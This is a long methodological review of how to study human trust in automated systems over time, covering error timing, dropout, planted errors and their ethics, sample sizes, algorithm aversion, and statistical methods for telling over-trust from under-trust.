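The same difficulty affects comparisons between tasks. Hümmer and colleagues report accuracies of 95.2%, 81.0%, 66.7% and 47.8% on four increasingly complex types of problem. The first three figures correspond to 20, 17 and 14 people out of 21, and the last to 11 out of 23. The figures may come from different waves, or some people may have skipped questions. Either way, part of the decline could be due to differences in who answered.

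The researchers call the study a pilot. They used only descriptive statistics and say it can't establish causes without a control group. A later study can avoid the problem of changing samples by giving each person a code that links their answers across waves, and by reporting the people who answered every wave separately from those who joined later. New recruits are still useful as a check. If their answers resemble those the long-standing participants gave in their first wave, events outside the study have probably not changed people's answers much.

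### How the order of errors shapes trust

Trust tends to rise when an accurate system keeps working. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), people estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with an AI's advice. When the model was highly accurate, their reported trust rose over the cases and their reliance did not decline.

The same research group then tested how the timing of an error affects trust and reliance. In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after seeing an AI's advice. Reported trust fell significantly after both early and late errors but recovered quickly, while reliance fell significantly only after early errors. Kahr and colleagues suggest that people who have seen a system perform well become more tolerant of an occasional mistake.

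Such tolerance isn't necessarily over-trust, because a late mistake is weaker evidence against a system than an early one. Researchers can tell whether users have become too tolerant only by comparing that tolerance with the system's true accuracy.

Tolmeijer and colleagues gave each of eight groups a different order of sessions with right and wrong recommendations. People whose only accurate session came first reported higher average trust over the three sessions than people whose only accurate session came last. The researchers take this as evidence that first impressions matter.

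But an average over all sessions favours early successes even if first impressions have no special weight. Suppose everyone starts with a trust of 4. After an accurate session, trust moves halfway towards 6, and after an inaccurate one it moves halfway towards 2:

| Order of sessions | After session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 5.00 | 3.50 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
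| Wrong, wrong, right | 3.00 | 2.50 | 4.25 | 3.25 |

People who have the accurate session first give higher ratings on average because that session affects all three of their ratings, while an accurate final session affects only one. Yet they finish with much lower trust. A fairer test of first impressions would compare final ratings, after everyone has seen the same number of mistakes.

The records of behaviour in the housing study are more informative. Among people who opened a wrong recommendation in the second session, 30% to 44% submitted it if their first session had been accurate, compared with 0% to 20% if it had been inaccurate. An accurate first session seems to have made people check less. But the effect did not keep growing. After two accurate sessions, only 11% submitted a wrong recommendation in the third. By then participants were finding the right house 92% of the time, up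 from 66% in the second session, so practice may have helped them spot bad advice. Each percentage for wrong recommendations comes from only about 10 to 22 people.

### Errors that users can't see

An error can affect trust only if the user notices it or learns about it later. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 111 people 40 pictures of insects and similar animals, each with a label supposedly produced by a classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Half the participants saw all the right labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. About half of all participants had studied entomology at university.

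The order of correct and incorrect labels made little difference to the novices, who trusted the classifier and overestimated its accuracy either way. Trained participants who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as mistakes appeared, while those who saw the mistakes first began with low trust and hardly raised it. One of the latter group noticed that the labels had improved but still distrusted the classifier because its mistakes had been "too scandalous".

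The participants' final estimates of accuracy are better evidence for the effect of first impressions than the averages in the housing study, because everyone had seen the same 40 labels. Trained participants who had started with the right labels gave significantly higher estimates. However, the order was extreme, since a real system seldom gets 21 cases in a row wrong and then 19 in a row right. The experiment was also short, at about 20 minutes.

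Before planting an error, researchers should therefore test whether people like their participants can find it when told to look. If they can't, participants who don't react to the error lack the knowledge to spot it, and paying closer attention wouldn't have helped.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* that both the severity and the timing of errors affected trust. They showed 364 people a classifier that made mild or severe errors at the beginning, at the end, at random points or never. In a long study, every participant should get an error of the same severity at a randomly chosen point within a set period. If the error always came on the last day, researchers couldn't tell its effect from that of fatigue.

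One planted error is usually enough, because a user who has caught one will look for more. Researchers should count the planted error in the accuracy the user experienced but not in the system's true accuracy.

### What participants know in advance

The driving research Mohseni and colleagues cite on growing trust consists of two simulator experiments at Ulm University. In the second, 47 people rode in an automated car and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each overtaking manoeuvre. For some of them, the car malfunctioned partway through, signalled, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Before the drive, the researchers told about half the participants that reflections from large white surfaces could confuse the sensors, and let them experience a malfunction in practice.

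| Group | Rating before | Rating right after | Next rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malfunction, not informed | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction, informed | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| No malfunction, not informed | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| No malfunction, informed | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 |

Trust fell by about half a point among uninformed people who experienced the malfunction, and had almost recovered by the next rating. Among informed people, trust fell no more in those who experienced the malfunction than in those who didn't. With only 11 to 13 people in each group, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

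The explanation probably helped more than the practice. In the first experiment, all participants had already experienced an unexplained malfunction during practice, and trust still fell from 5.69 to 5.06 when another occurred during the drive.

Researchers who send a questionnaire once a week could miss such a dip. They need one rating soon after a planted error and another several uses later. The questionnaire should also stay the same length each time. The Ulm researchers asked extra questions at the rating right after the malfunction, and suspect these made some people more critical, including people whose car had worked perfectly.

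The results also complicate informed consent. Warning people that a mistake is coming can change how they react to it, but they can't properly agree to a study without knowing that researchers may mislead them. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone at the start that the system makes mistakes and that the researchers may add some, without saying when or what kind.

### Limits on planted errors in driving and medicine

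Researchers should not plant errors in a car on a public road or in the care of a real patient. A false steering command endangers passengers and pedestrians who never agreed to take part. A false "all clear" on a scan could delay a cancer diagnosis, and even a second doctor who checks every case may miss the cancer. The driver's or doctor's consent doesn't solve this problem, because other people bear much of the risk.

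When the stakes are lower, a planted error can be acceptable if an ethics board has approved it, the harm is small and someone can undo it. A chatbot's invented reference meets this standard in a practice essay but not in a court filing.

After the study, researchers have to tell participants which errors were planted, because otherwise someone may go on under-trusting a system for an error it never made. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed all their participants, including those who left partway through, and let them have their data deleted.

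Simulators and recorded cases both avoid the danger. Simulators let people experience a failure with their hands on a wheel, though they know they can't be hurt. Recorded cases are cheaper. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) showed 42 people 30 videos of situations in which a driver might have to take over. The system was right in 95%, 80% or 70% of cases. People's reported trust quickly followed the system's accuracy, whether the researchers had led them to start with too much trust or too little. Their behaviour still depended on that starting point, so a study with recorded cases should measure behaviour as well as ratings.

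Doctors can review archived scans with known diagnoses, some with false AI markings, as long as the results stay out of patients' records. They may look more carefully than they would on a busy ward, or less carefully because no patient depends on the result.

Researchers can also put the error in a harmless side task. After the fifth session, Akbulut and colleagues had people choose among an AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household item. Some of the suggested uses were impossible. The researchers led participants to believe that a bonus depended partly on their choices, but paid everyone in full. However, it is uncertain whether someone who accepts an impossible use for a household item would also accept bad advice about their marriage.

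The last substitute is to wait for natural failures and send a short questionnaire after each one. These failures have real consequences, but they don't happen at random. If a navigation app fails mostly in snow, drivers may trust it less afterwards because driving in snow was frightening. Comparing these drivers with others who made similar trips in the same snow without a failure would help to separate the effect of the failure from the effect of the snow.

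### How many people to recruit

To compare the averages of two groups, researchers need roughly 16 × (*s*/*d*)² people in each, where *s* is the standard deviation (how much individuals typically differ from the average) and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If estimates of an app's accuracy have a standard deviation of 15 points and the smallest difference worth detecting is 5 points, each group needs 16 × 3² = 144 people.

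Measuring the same people twice can reduce this number. If people's first and last estimates correlate at 0.7, the standard deviation of the change is 15 × √(2 × 0.3), or about 11.6 points. Comparing the average change in two groups then requires about 86 people in each.

A planted error that people either catch or miss gives less information per person. If the share of people who catch it falls from 60% to 40%, researchers need about 8 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6)/0.2² = 96 people in each group to detect the change. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take nearly 400 in each group.

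These are the numbers who have to finish. Some people leave even when a study lasts a week or less:

| Study | Length | Started | Finished | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 daily sessions | 1,107 | 999 | 90% |
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | 3 sessions in a week | 255 | 203 | 80% |

The first row counts only people who completed the first session. Of the 1,381 people who filled in the initial survey, 992 (72%) reached the final analysis. Akbulut and colleagues had aimed for 1,140, more than the simple formula requires, because they wanted at least a 90% chance of detecting small effects and corrected for testing many outcomes. They also paid a completion bonus and sent reminders, which probably helped keep people in the study.

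Letting participants choose whether to use the system further reduces the number who can be included in the analysis. Tolmeijer and colleagues left 26 people out of their analysis of trust because they never used the recommendations and so had nothing to rate. The reported statistics imply that the main test covered only 154 people, or 60% of the 255 who started, probably because others had skipped the recommendations in some sessions.

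For a study with eight weeks of optional use, researchers should plan for no more than 60% of participants to provide complete data. A study that needs 96 people in each of two groups should therefore recruit 160 for each, or 320 in all. Recruiting more people makes the estimates more precise, but it can't correct the bias if those who leave trusted the system less than those who stay.

### An eight-week schedule

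The schedule below is for a hypothetical navigation app that gets 95% of routes right, and for drivers who make about ten trips a week. Researchers recruit 320 drivers who have never used the app and randomly assign half to start in week 2 and half in week 7.

Researchers should first run a small pilot. Akbulut and colleagues ran one for two days with 119 people, found that the chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional, and changed the chatbot's instructions before the main study.

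| Week | Early starters | Late starters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Drive without the app. Fill in the full trust questionnaire and estimate the app's accuracy on each kind of road. | The same |
| 2 | Start using the app. Estimate its accuracy after trips 5 and 10. | Drive without the app and answer the same questions. |
| 3 | Estimate its accuracy after trip 20. | Drive without the app and answer the same question. |
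| 4 | Use the app without any questions. | Drive without the app or any questions. |
| 5 | After trip 40, repeat the full questionnaire and the estimate, and predict where the app will fail. | Drive without the app and do the same tasks. |
| 6 | Take a break from the app. Estimate its accuracy at the start and end of the week. | Drive without the app and answer the same questions. |
| 7 | Use the app again. Estimate its accuracy after trip 50. | Start using the app. Estimate its accuracy after trips 5 and 10. |
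| 8 | After trip 60, repeat all the week 5 tasks. Then do the desk session. | After trip 20, do the same. |

Throughout the study, the researchers log trips, failures and any checks against a map. They grade the drivers' own routes in weeks 1 and 6 to measure unaided accuracy, and they keep sending the questionnaires to people who stop using the app.

In the desk session, each driver sits at a computer and plans 20 trips that nobody will drive. The app's suggestions are good except for one, which the researchers place at random between trips 6 and 15. The bad suggestion leads through a closed road, which anyone who opens the map can see is closed. Drivers rate their trust after every second trip, so they can't tell from the timing of the questions which trip contains the error. At the end, the researchers tell them about the planted error.

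If fewer early starters than late starters open the map and catch the error, the extra 40 trips probably made the early starters less careful. The estimates they gave just before the session help show whether they also expected too much of the app. Researchers can also compare the late starters' first 20 trips with the early starters' first 20, which took place five weeks earlier. If the estimates change in the same way over both sets of trips, outside events probably had little effect on the estimates.

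Four months later, the researchers could ask everyone for one more estimate and ask whether they have used the app since. The answers would show how much of the change has lasted.

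## Finding under-trust when people stop using the system

The effects of under-trust are usually less visible than those of over-trust, which can end in a crash that investigators trace back to the automation. A driver who ignores a good route from her navigation app arrives ten minutes late, blames the traffic and never learns that the app would have got her there on time. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, operators' under-trust did contribute to a rail accident in Baltimore. But most under-trust causes no accident to investigate, and the people who under-trust a system may leave the study.

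Measures based on single decisions miss people who have stopped using a system, because those people no longer see its advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), for example, participants with no experience of AI who read text explanations kept 23.3% of their wrong first answers despite correct advice, which the researchers count as under-trust.

### How dropout hides under-trust

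Suppose 100 drivers start using an app that gets 90% of routes right. Sixty enthusiasts believe it gets 97% right, 40 sceptics believe it gets 60% right, and nobody changes their mind over eight weeks. Six enthusiasts and 30 sceptics drop out.

| | Enthusiasts | Sceptics | Average estimate | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Week 1 | 60 | 40 | 82.2% | −7.8 |
| Week 8 | 54 | 10 | 91.2% | +1.2 |

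Researchers who compared the two averages would conclude that under-trust had become slight over-trust. The dropout in this example isn't extreme, since 18 of the 51 gig drivers who started the earnings study didn't finish it.

Comparing only the 64 people who answered both times removes the false trend, because their average was 91.2% in week 1 too. But it also excludes the 30 sceptics who left, and they were most of the people under-trusting the app. Researchers should also report an average that includes each leaver's last estimate, which is still 82.2%. Leavers' opinions can change, so it is better to keep asking them for estimates after they leave.

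### Why under-trust can last

People who overrate a system tend to keep using it and find out about its mistakes, while people who underrate it tend to avoid it and so see nothing that would correct them. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a stove again, even a cold one.

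The effect can produce under-trust even if everyone's estimate of the system's accuracy matches what they have seen. Suppose an app gets 80% of routes right and drivers get 70% right on their own. Each driver tries the app for five trips and stops using it if it gets fewer than 70% of them right. About 26% of drivers see three or fewer good routes and stop, believing on average that the app is right 55% of the time. Those who continue estimate about 80% on average after 100 trips.

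Across all the drivers, the average estimate after five trips was 80%, which was correct. It later fell to about 74%, because experience corrected the estimates of the lucky drivers but not those of the unlucky ones. A survey of current users would miss this drop and find almost perfect calibration.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who don't quit but choose an option less often when they think it is inferior. So when someone starts using a system less often, it is a good time to ask what they think of it.

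### Abandoning algorithms after seeing them err

Some people reject a system even after seeing it outperform them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with 2,367 people. Participants forecast how well business students had done, or how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. They chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, which were usually their own but in one experiment somebody else's. Before choosing, some participants saw 10 or 15 of the model's forecasts along with the true results.

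The human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for students and 90–97% more for states. Yet people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of people who had seen both sets of forecasts, although 83% of them had seen the model do better.

The participants' own estimates suggest that this was not under-trust, although it looks like a clear case. In the first experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants what share of forecasts would fall within five percentile points of a student's true rank. Each forecast that close earned $1, so dividing the average bonuses for ten forecasts by $10 gives the actual shares.

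| What participants had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 46.5% | 37.0% |
| Their own forecasts | 47.6% | 27.2% |
| The model's forecasts | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Both | 36.7% | 31.6% |
| Actual share | 17.8% | 13.8% |

Every group overestimated the model's accuracy, though the groups that had seen it at work came closer to the truth. These groups also overestimated their own accuracy, so they misjudged how the two compared. Participants who had seen both the model's performance and their own rated the model slightly more accurate on average, but most still bet on themselves. They gave these estimates after choosing, so the choice may have influenced their answers. Still, a researcher who recorded only the choices would have diagnosed under-trust in people who thought the model was about twice as accurate as it was. To explain why someone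 has stopped using a system, researchers need that person's estimates of both their own accuracy and the system's.

Later experiments found mixed responses to errors. In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) had 452 people make forecasts with advice from a person or an algorithm. People relied equally on both if they hadn't seen the adviser perform. Seeing the algorithm err reduced their reliance on it, unless it visibly improved with practice. Seven preregistered studies by Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) may explain why, as they found that people tend to assume algorithms can't learn from mistakes. That assumption is often false, but it is correct for a product that stays the same between updates. Researchers should ask people who stop using a system whether they expect it to get better.

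Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, followed people for longer after a mistake. Their 87 participants forecast river levels over ten rounds, with advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or an expert. The first round's advice was so bad that anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens, but the advice was good after that. Immediately after the error, they found no difference between the two groups. By round 10, the weight given to the algorithm's advice had risen by about 0.3 more than the weight given to the expert's, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully.

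The difference is large but uncertain, since it reached the usual 5% significance level only after the researchers adjusted for people's initial expectations. The participants also could not stop seeing the advice, whereas a real user who has lost 30% of her money may never look at the good advice that follows.

In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), 143 students predicted whether a share price would rise or fall, or let an algorithm decide, in each of 40 rounds. They knew that the algorithm was right 70% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time. After every round, even if they had made their own prediction, they saw how much they would have earned by always using the algorithm. They chose it in 25.2% of decisions in the first five rounds and 51.1% in the last five.

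Most of the increase came in the first 20 rounds, and even at the end students decided against the algorithm about half the time. Filiz and colleagues had no group without this feedback, so some students may have delegated more because they were tired of guessing. The result is still encouraging for long-term studies because it suggests people who avoid a system can learn its value if they are shown what they are missing.

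In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), seeing outcomes generally increased people's use of AI advice on the next task, but seeing that the advice had hurt them reduced it. Kilburn and Jackson (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, found that prior experience with a decision aid lowered trust and that letting people customise the aid had no significant effect.

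*Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combines 32 experiments on remedies for algorithm aversion and finds a modest overall benefit (effect size 0.23). But some of these remedies, like some explanations, may only make people more compliant.

### Ignored alarms and overridden alerts

People can learn from false alarms to ignore genuine ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In the earlier example, 1 alarm in 11 was genuine, and an operator who knew this did not under-trust the alarm even if he disconnected it. Suppose each check takes 5 minutes and missing a genuine alarm leads to two hours of repairs. Checking 11 alarms takes 55 minutes and saves 120, so the operator should check them. If he believes only 1 in 50 is genuine, he under-trusts the alarms, and ignoring them seems sensible to him because he would spend 250 minutes on checks to save 120.

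An unanswered alarm may also mean that the operator had already dealt with the problem. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 warnings from real air traffic control operations that two aircraft might come too close. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they were neglecting true ones. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

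Software warns doctors about allergies, harmful drug combinations and unsuitable doses. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts. Those rates can't show how many overrides were mistakes.

In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that doctors overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts, and reviewers judged an average of 53% of the overrides appropriate. Doctors overrode allergy alerts and alerts about patients' kidney function at almost the same rate, 77% and 78%, but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital that looked only at override rates would miss this difference.

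Haste may explain even the inappropriate overrides. If doctors dismiss every alert after half a second, they can't be judging the advice, and they won't notice if an update removes most of the false alarms. Researchers should log how long each alert stays open and ask doctors how many of the next 100 alerts of each kind they expect to be useful.

### Fighter pilots and automatic collision avoidance

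US Air Force researchers have studied trust in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, since before its introduction. This safety system briefly takes control of an F-16 fighter to stop it from flying into the ground. Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* explains that such crashes are a leading cause of pilots' deaths, and that the system can save a pilot who has passed out during a hard turn.

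The research began with a case study from 2012 to 2014 on how culture and organisation affect trust in the system, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) analysed the system's development. Test pilots' trust depended on whether the system avoided needless takeovers, whether it flew the kind of recovery they would have flown, and whether training let them verify its reliability.

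The Air Force introduced Auto-GCAS in September 2014 and planned to follow operational pilots for four years. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* used a survey of 142 F-16 pilots, taken shortly after the introduction, to study how useful and easy to use they found the system and how this related to their use of it. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler et al., 2017) reported on the first year of interviews. Interviewers asked pilots how their opinions had formed and changed, how well they understood the system, what stories they had heard about it and whether it had affected how they flew. Pilots generally trusted it, partly because it had saved lives.

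*Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators (ASASI), describes fierce resistance from pilots and a long delay before the system entered service. It also reports four confirmed saves. *Automation saves another pilot*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, describes a case in which a student woke up to hear his instructor shouting at him to recover.

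The early resistance may not have been under-trust. A system that takes control needlessly can be dangerous in combat, so pilots had reason to be wary until engineers had shown that this one rarely did. To judge whether the pilots trusted it too little, researchers would need to compare how many needless takeovers the pilots expected with how many occurred. The studies also drew on test pilots first and operational pilots later, so differences between the stages can't show how any individual's opinion changed.

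Auto-GCAS intervenes whether or not the pilot has decided to rely on it, so even a sceptic can see it work, or hear about it from a colleague it saved. That may partly explain why the resistance faded. Users have to open a navigation app themselves, so sceptics who leave it closed don't get this evidence.

ASASI also attributes a 2015 Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed 11 people to distrust. The crew became disoriented in fog at night and had prepared the automatic hover, but engaged it far too late. Disorientation could equally explain the delay, and nobody survived to clarify the cause. To learn why people fail to use a system in an emergency, researchers have to ask about users' expectations beforehand.

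### Other reasons for not using a system

| Reason | Evidence that would point to it |
| --- | --- |
| Under-trust | She expects the system to be right less often than it is, and says this is why she stopped. |
| Justified refusal | Her estimate is about right, and she does better without the system. |
| Lack of need | She has few occasions to use it, or already knows the answer. |
| Poor usability | She rates its accuracy highly but gives up halfway through using it. |
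| Privacy | She would use it if it kept her data on her own device. |
| Keeping a skill | She uses it when the stakes are high and practises without it at other times. |
| Reputation | She overrides it more when her manager can see her decisions. |

People can have a rational reason to reject good advice if doing so helps their reputation. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a theoretical model in which a worker overrides an algorithm even when his own information is less accurate, because doing so can make him look skilled. If he never overrode it, he might find it hard to justify keeping his job. Showing him the algorithm's excellent record won't solve this, since he may already know it.

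A driver who stops using the app over privacy may think its routes are excellent but doubt that the company will protect her location data. To tell whether she under-trusts the company, researchers would have to check how it handles data, separately from the app's accuracy. People may also stop using a system to keep a skill, which can be reasonable given the possible deskilling in the Polish colonoscopy study.

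A person may have several reasons for not using an app, and the first one she gives may just be the easiest to say. "I never got round to it" could mean that she didn't need the app or that she expected little from it.

### Following people who stop

Researchers should decide before the study what counts as stopping, for example two weeks in which a driver made at least five trips and used the app for none of them. Without the minimum number of trips, a driver who stayed at home for two weeks would be counted as having stopped, even though they hadn't rejected the app. Researchers should also let people who stop using the app stay in the study, and pay them the same as other participants for answering questionnaires.

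When someone stops using the app, researchers should send her a short questionnaire within a few days. They should ask for her reasons in her own words before showing her a list of possible reasons. They should also ask how accurate she thinks the app is and how accurate she thinks she is herself. In a longer interview, they can then go through the last few trips on which she used the app and the first few on which she didn't. The interviewer shouldn't work for the app's developer, since people may soften their criticism out of politeness.

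With her permission, researchers can keep running the app in the background without showing her its advice. For each trip, they record the route it would have suggested and grade both that route and the one she took. Suppose 20 drivers who quit make 400 trips in this way:

| | Driver's route good | Driver's route bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| App's route good | 240 | 80 |
| App's route bad | 40 | 40 |

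The app would have been right on 320 trips (80%), and the drivers were right on 280 (70%). If the drivers had estimated the app's accuracy at 60%, they under-trusted it by 20 percentage points, and by avoiding it they took 40 fewer good routes than the app would have given them. Researchers should make this comparison separately for each kind of road. Routes nobody drove are harder to grade, since researchers have to rely on traffic data, which may miss a locked gate or a flooded lane.

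People who stopped using the app over privacy concerns will probably refuse to let researchers log their trips, and those who agree may be very different from them. Researchers can offer a paper diary instead and later run the app on the trips recorded in it, or at least report how many people refused.

After collecting the last estimates, researchers can show a random half of the consenting non-users how the app would have performed on their trips. They should include every trip or a random sample, mistakes included, because showing only the app's successes could create over-trust. The other half see their results only after a few more weeks, so researchers can tell how many people would have returned to the app anyway.

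If the drivers who see the results raise their estimates towards 80% and start using the app again, they had probably stayed away because they underrated it. If their estimates rise but they still don't use it, researchers should look for another reason, such as usability or privacy. Some drivers may keep their estimates at 60% because they don't believe the results. Letting them grade a few of the app's routes themselves may be more convincing.

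## Telling over-trust from under-trust in the data

At the end of a long study, researchers have each participant's estimates of the system's accuracy, trust ratings and choices, as well as test results for the system and the user. Averaging these too early can easily lead to the wrong diagnosis. It is safer to plot each person's answers first, then compute gaps for each kind of case, fit a model that separates change within a person from differences between people, and finally test whether participants' behaviour follows their beliefs.

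### Plotting each person

The average estimate may not match any individual user's estimate. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and 20 users all estimate its accuracy at 75% in week 1. By week 8, ten of them say 95% and the other ten still say 75%. Half are now perfectly calibrated and half under-trust the system by 20 points, but the average of 85% suggests that everyone under-trusts it by 10.

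Averages can also hide differences in behaviour. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, note that people in studies of advice typically move about 30% of the way towards it. They could be doing this every time, or ignoring the advice 70% of the time and adopting it fully the rest of the time. Love and colleagues had 89 people make many similar judgements about the share of blue and orange pixels in an image, and plotted each person's responses separately. Simple averaging was the most common pattern, but some people gave less weight to advice that was far from their own first answer, and others gave it more. Earlier studies that pooled their participants had disagreed about the effect of distant advice, perhaps because they had different mixtures of people.

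### Computing a gap for each kind of case

Suppose a bookkeeper asks a chatbot about tax. The chatbot is right in 95% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones, and 90% of her cases are routine. Without it, she is right in 80% of each. These are her estimates of its accuracy:

| Cases | True accuracy | Estimate in week 1 | Gap | Estimate in week 8 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 95% | 75% | −20 | 92% | −3 |
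| Unusual | 60% | 70% | +10 | 90% | +30 |
| All, weighted by frequency | 91.5% | 74.5% | −17 | 91.8% | +0.3 |

By week 8, she over-trusts the chatbot by 30 points in unusual cases and slightly under-trusts it in routine ones. Unusual cases are only a tenth of the total, so they add just 3 points to the overall gap, and routine cases take away 2.7. The week 8 average would therefore suggest almost perfect calibration, while a single session in week 1 would suggest under-trust.

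The gaps lead to worse decisions if she knows her own accuracy and follows the chatbot whenever she believes it is more accurate than she is. She then works alone on everything in week 1 and follows the chatbot on everything in week 8. She would do best to follow it in routine cases and use her own judgement in unusual ones.

| Mistakes per 1,000 cases | Routine | Unusual | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
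| Week 1: works alone | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Week 8: always follows the chatbot | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Best policy | 45 | 20 | 65 |

Her under-trust in week 1 caused far more mistakes than her over-trust in week 8. Over-trust was still the more serious problem if a mistake in an unusual case does more than 6.75 times as much harm as one in a routine case.

A general warning to trust the chatbot less could make things worse. If the warning lowered both of her week 8 estimates by 15 points, to 77% and 75%, she would go back to working alone on everything. She needs to learn that the chatbot is much less accurate in unusual cases.

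### Separating change within a person from differences between people

With many users, researchers can summarise the gaps with a mixed model. This is a regression that gives each person a line of their own, while assuming that the lines vary around a common average:

gap of person *i* in week *t* = (*a* + *aᵢ*) + (*b* + *bᵢ*) × *t* + error

Here *a* is the average starting gap and *b* is the average change per week. *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are person *i*'s differences from those averages, and the error is how far each measured gap falls from that person's line. The model is "mixed" because it combines effects that everyone shares with effects that vary between people.

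Researchers should fit separate lines for each kind of case, because the same slope can be an improvement in one and a deterioration in another. The bookkeeper's gap rises towards zero in routine cases, by about 2.4 points a week, but it rises away from zero in unusual ones, by about 2.9.

Each person should answer at least three times, and preferably more. A straight line fits any two answers exactly, so with only two the model can't separate real change from error. If beliefs change quickly at first, researchers can measure time by how many times a person's total uses have doubled, instead of in weeks.

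A mixed model also uses the answers of people who left early. In the earlier example, where most of the sceptics dropped out, it would show that nobody had changed, as long as the sceptics answered more than once before leaving.

Akbulut and colleagues used mixed models in their five-day chatbot study. In the model of how close people felt to the chatbot, starting points had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and slopes had a standard deviation of about 0.35 points per session. A difference of one standard deviation in slope adds up to about 1.4 points from the first session to the fifth, so people differed considerably in how much they changed. The researchers included individual slopes only where the software could fit them. Leaving them out is a common compromise, but it assumes everyone changes at the same rate, which can make the average change look more certain than it is.

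### Testing whether behaviour follows belief

Suppose a sceptic believes a system is right about 70% of the time and follows half of its answers, while an enthusiast believes it is right 95% of the time and follows 90% of them. Across these two people, higher belief goes with following the system more. But if neither acts differently when her own belief changes, correcting the enthusiast's belief may not change how often she follows the system. To check, researchers can subtract each person's average belief from each of her belief ratings and see whether she follows the system more when her belief is above her average.

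In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) compared trust ratings with delegation choices among 56 engineering students in Milan. Each student saw an AI's answers to questions about seven videos. After each answer, they rated their trust from 0 to 4, then said whether they would reject the AI's help on a similar task, use it but verify the result, or delegate fully. When a student's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing an option that relied more on the AI were about 15 times as high (95% confidence interval 7 to 31).

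Even so, students often wanted to check an AI they trusted. They gave the top trust rating 64 times, and in 37 of these cases they still said they would verify. After controlling for trust, the odds of choosing a more trusting option rose by about 22% with each further task. Growing familiarity or fatigue could explain this rise. Because students rated their trust just before saying what they would do, some may have wanted their answers to be consistent.

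In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of AI financial advice, trust predicted reliance almost as strongly within people (a standardised coefficient of 0.53) as in analyses that did not separate within-person from between-person differences (about 0.59).

Researchers can test whether belief comes before behaviour by using each estimate of the AI's accuracy to predict the person's next decision. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) did this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* with 240 people, who each made 30 decisions about whether to let an AI answer for them. The higher a person's last estimate, the more likely they were to delegate. But the main statistical model did not separate differences between people from changes within each person, so part of this link may come from optimistic people delegating more throughout.

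Reliance also depends on users' confidence in their own ability. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), people writing with a language model gained about 0.11 points of trust in it per turn, on a 7-point scale, and lost about 0.12 points of confidence in themselves. Over ten turns, this changes the difference between trust and self-confidence by about 2.3 points. A user may therefore rely on a system more because she has become less confident in her own ability, and researchers who track only her opinion of the system will miss the reason.

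### Okamura and Yamada's detection rule

*Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) presents a rule for detecting miscalibrated trust from people's choices alone. The rule compares three probabilities: the system's chance of being right (*P*auto), the user's chance of being right without the system (*P*man), and the user's estimate of *P*auto (*P*trust).

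- Over-trust: *P*trust > *P*man > *P*auto. The user relies on the system although she would do better alone.
- Under-trust: *P*trust < *P*man < *P*auto. The user works alone although the system would do better.

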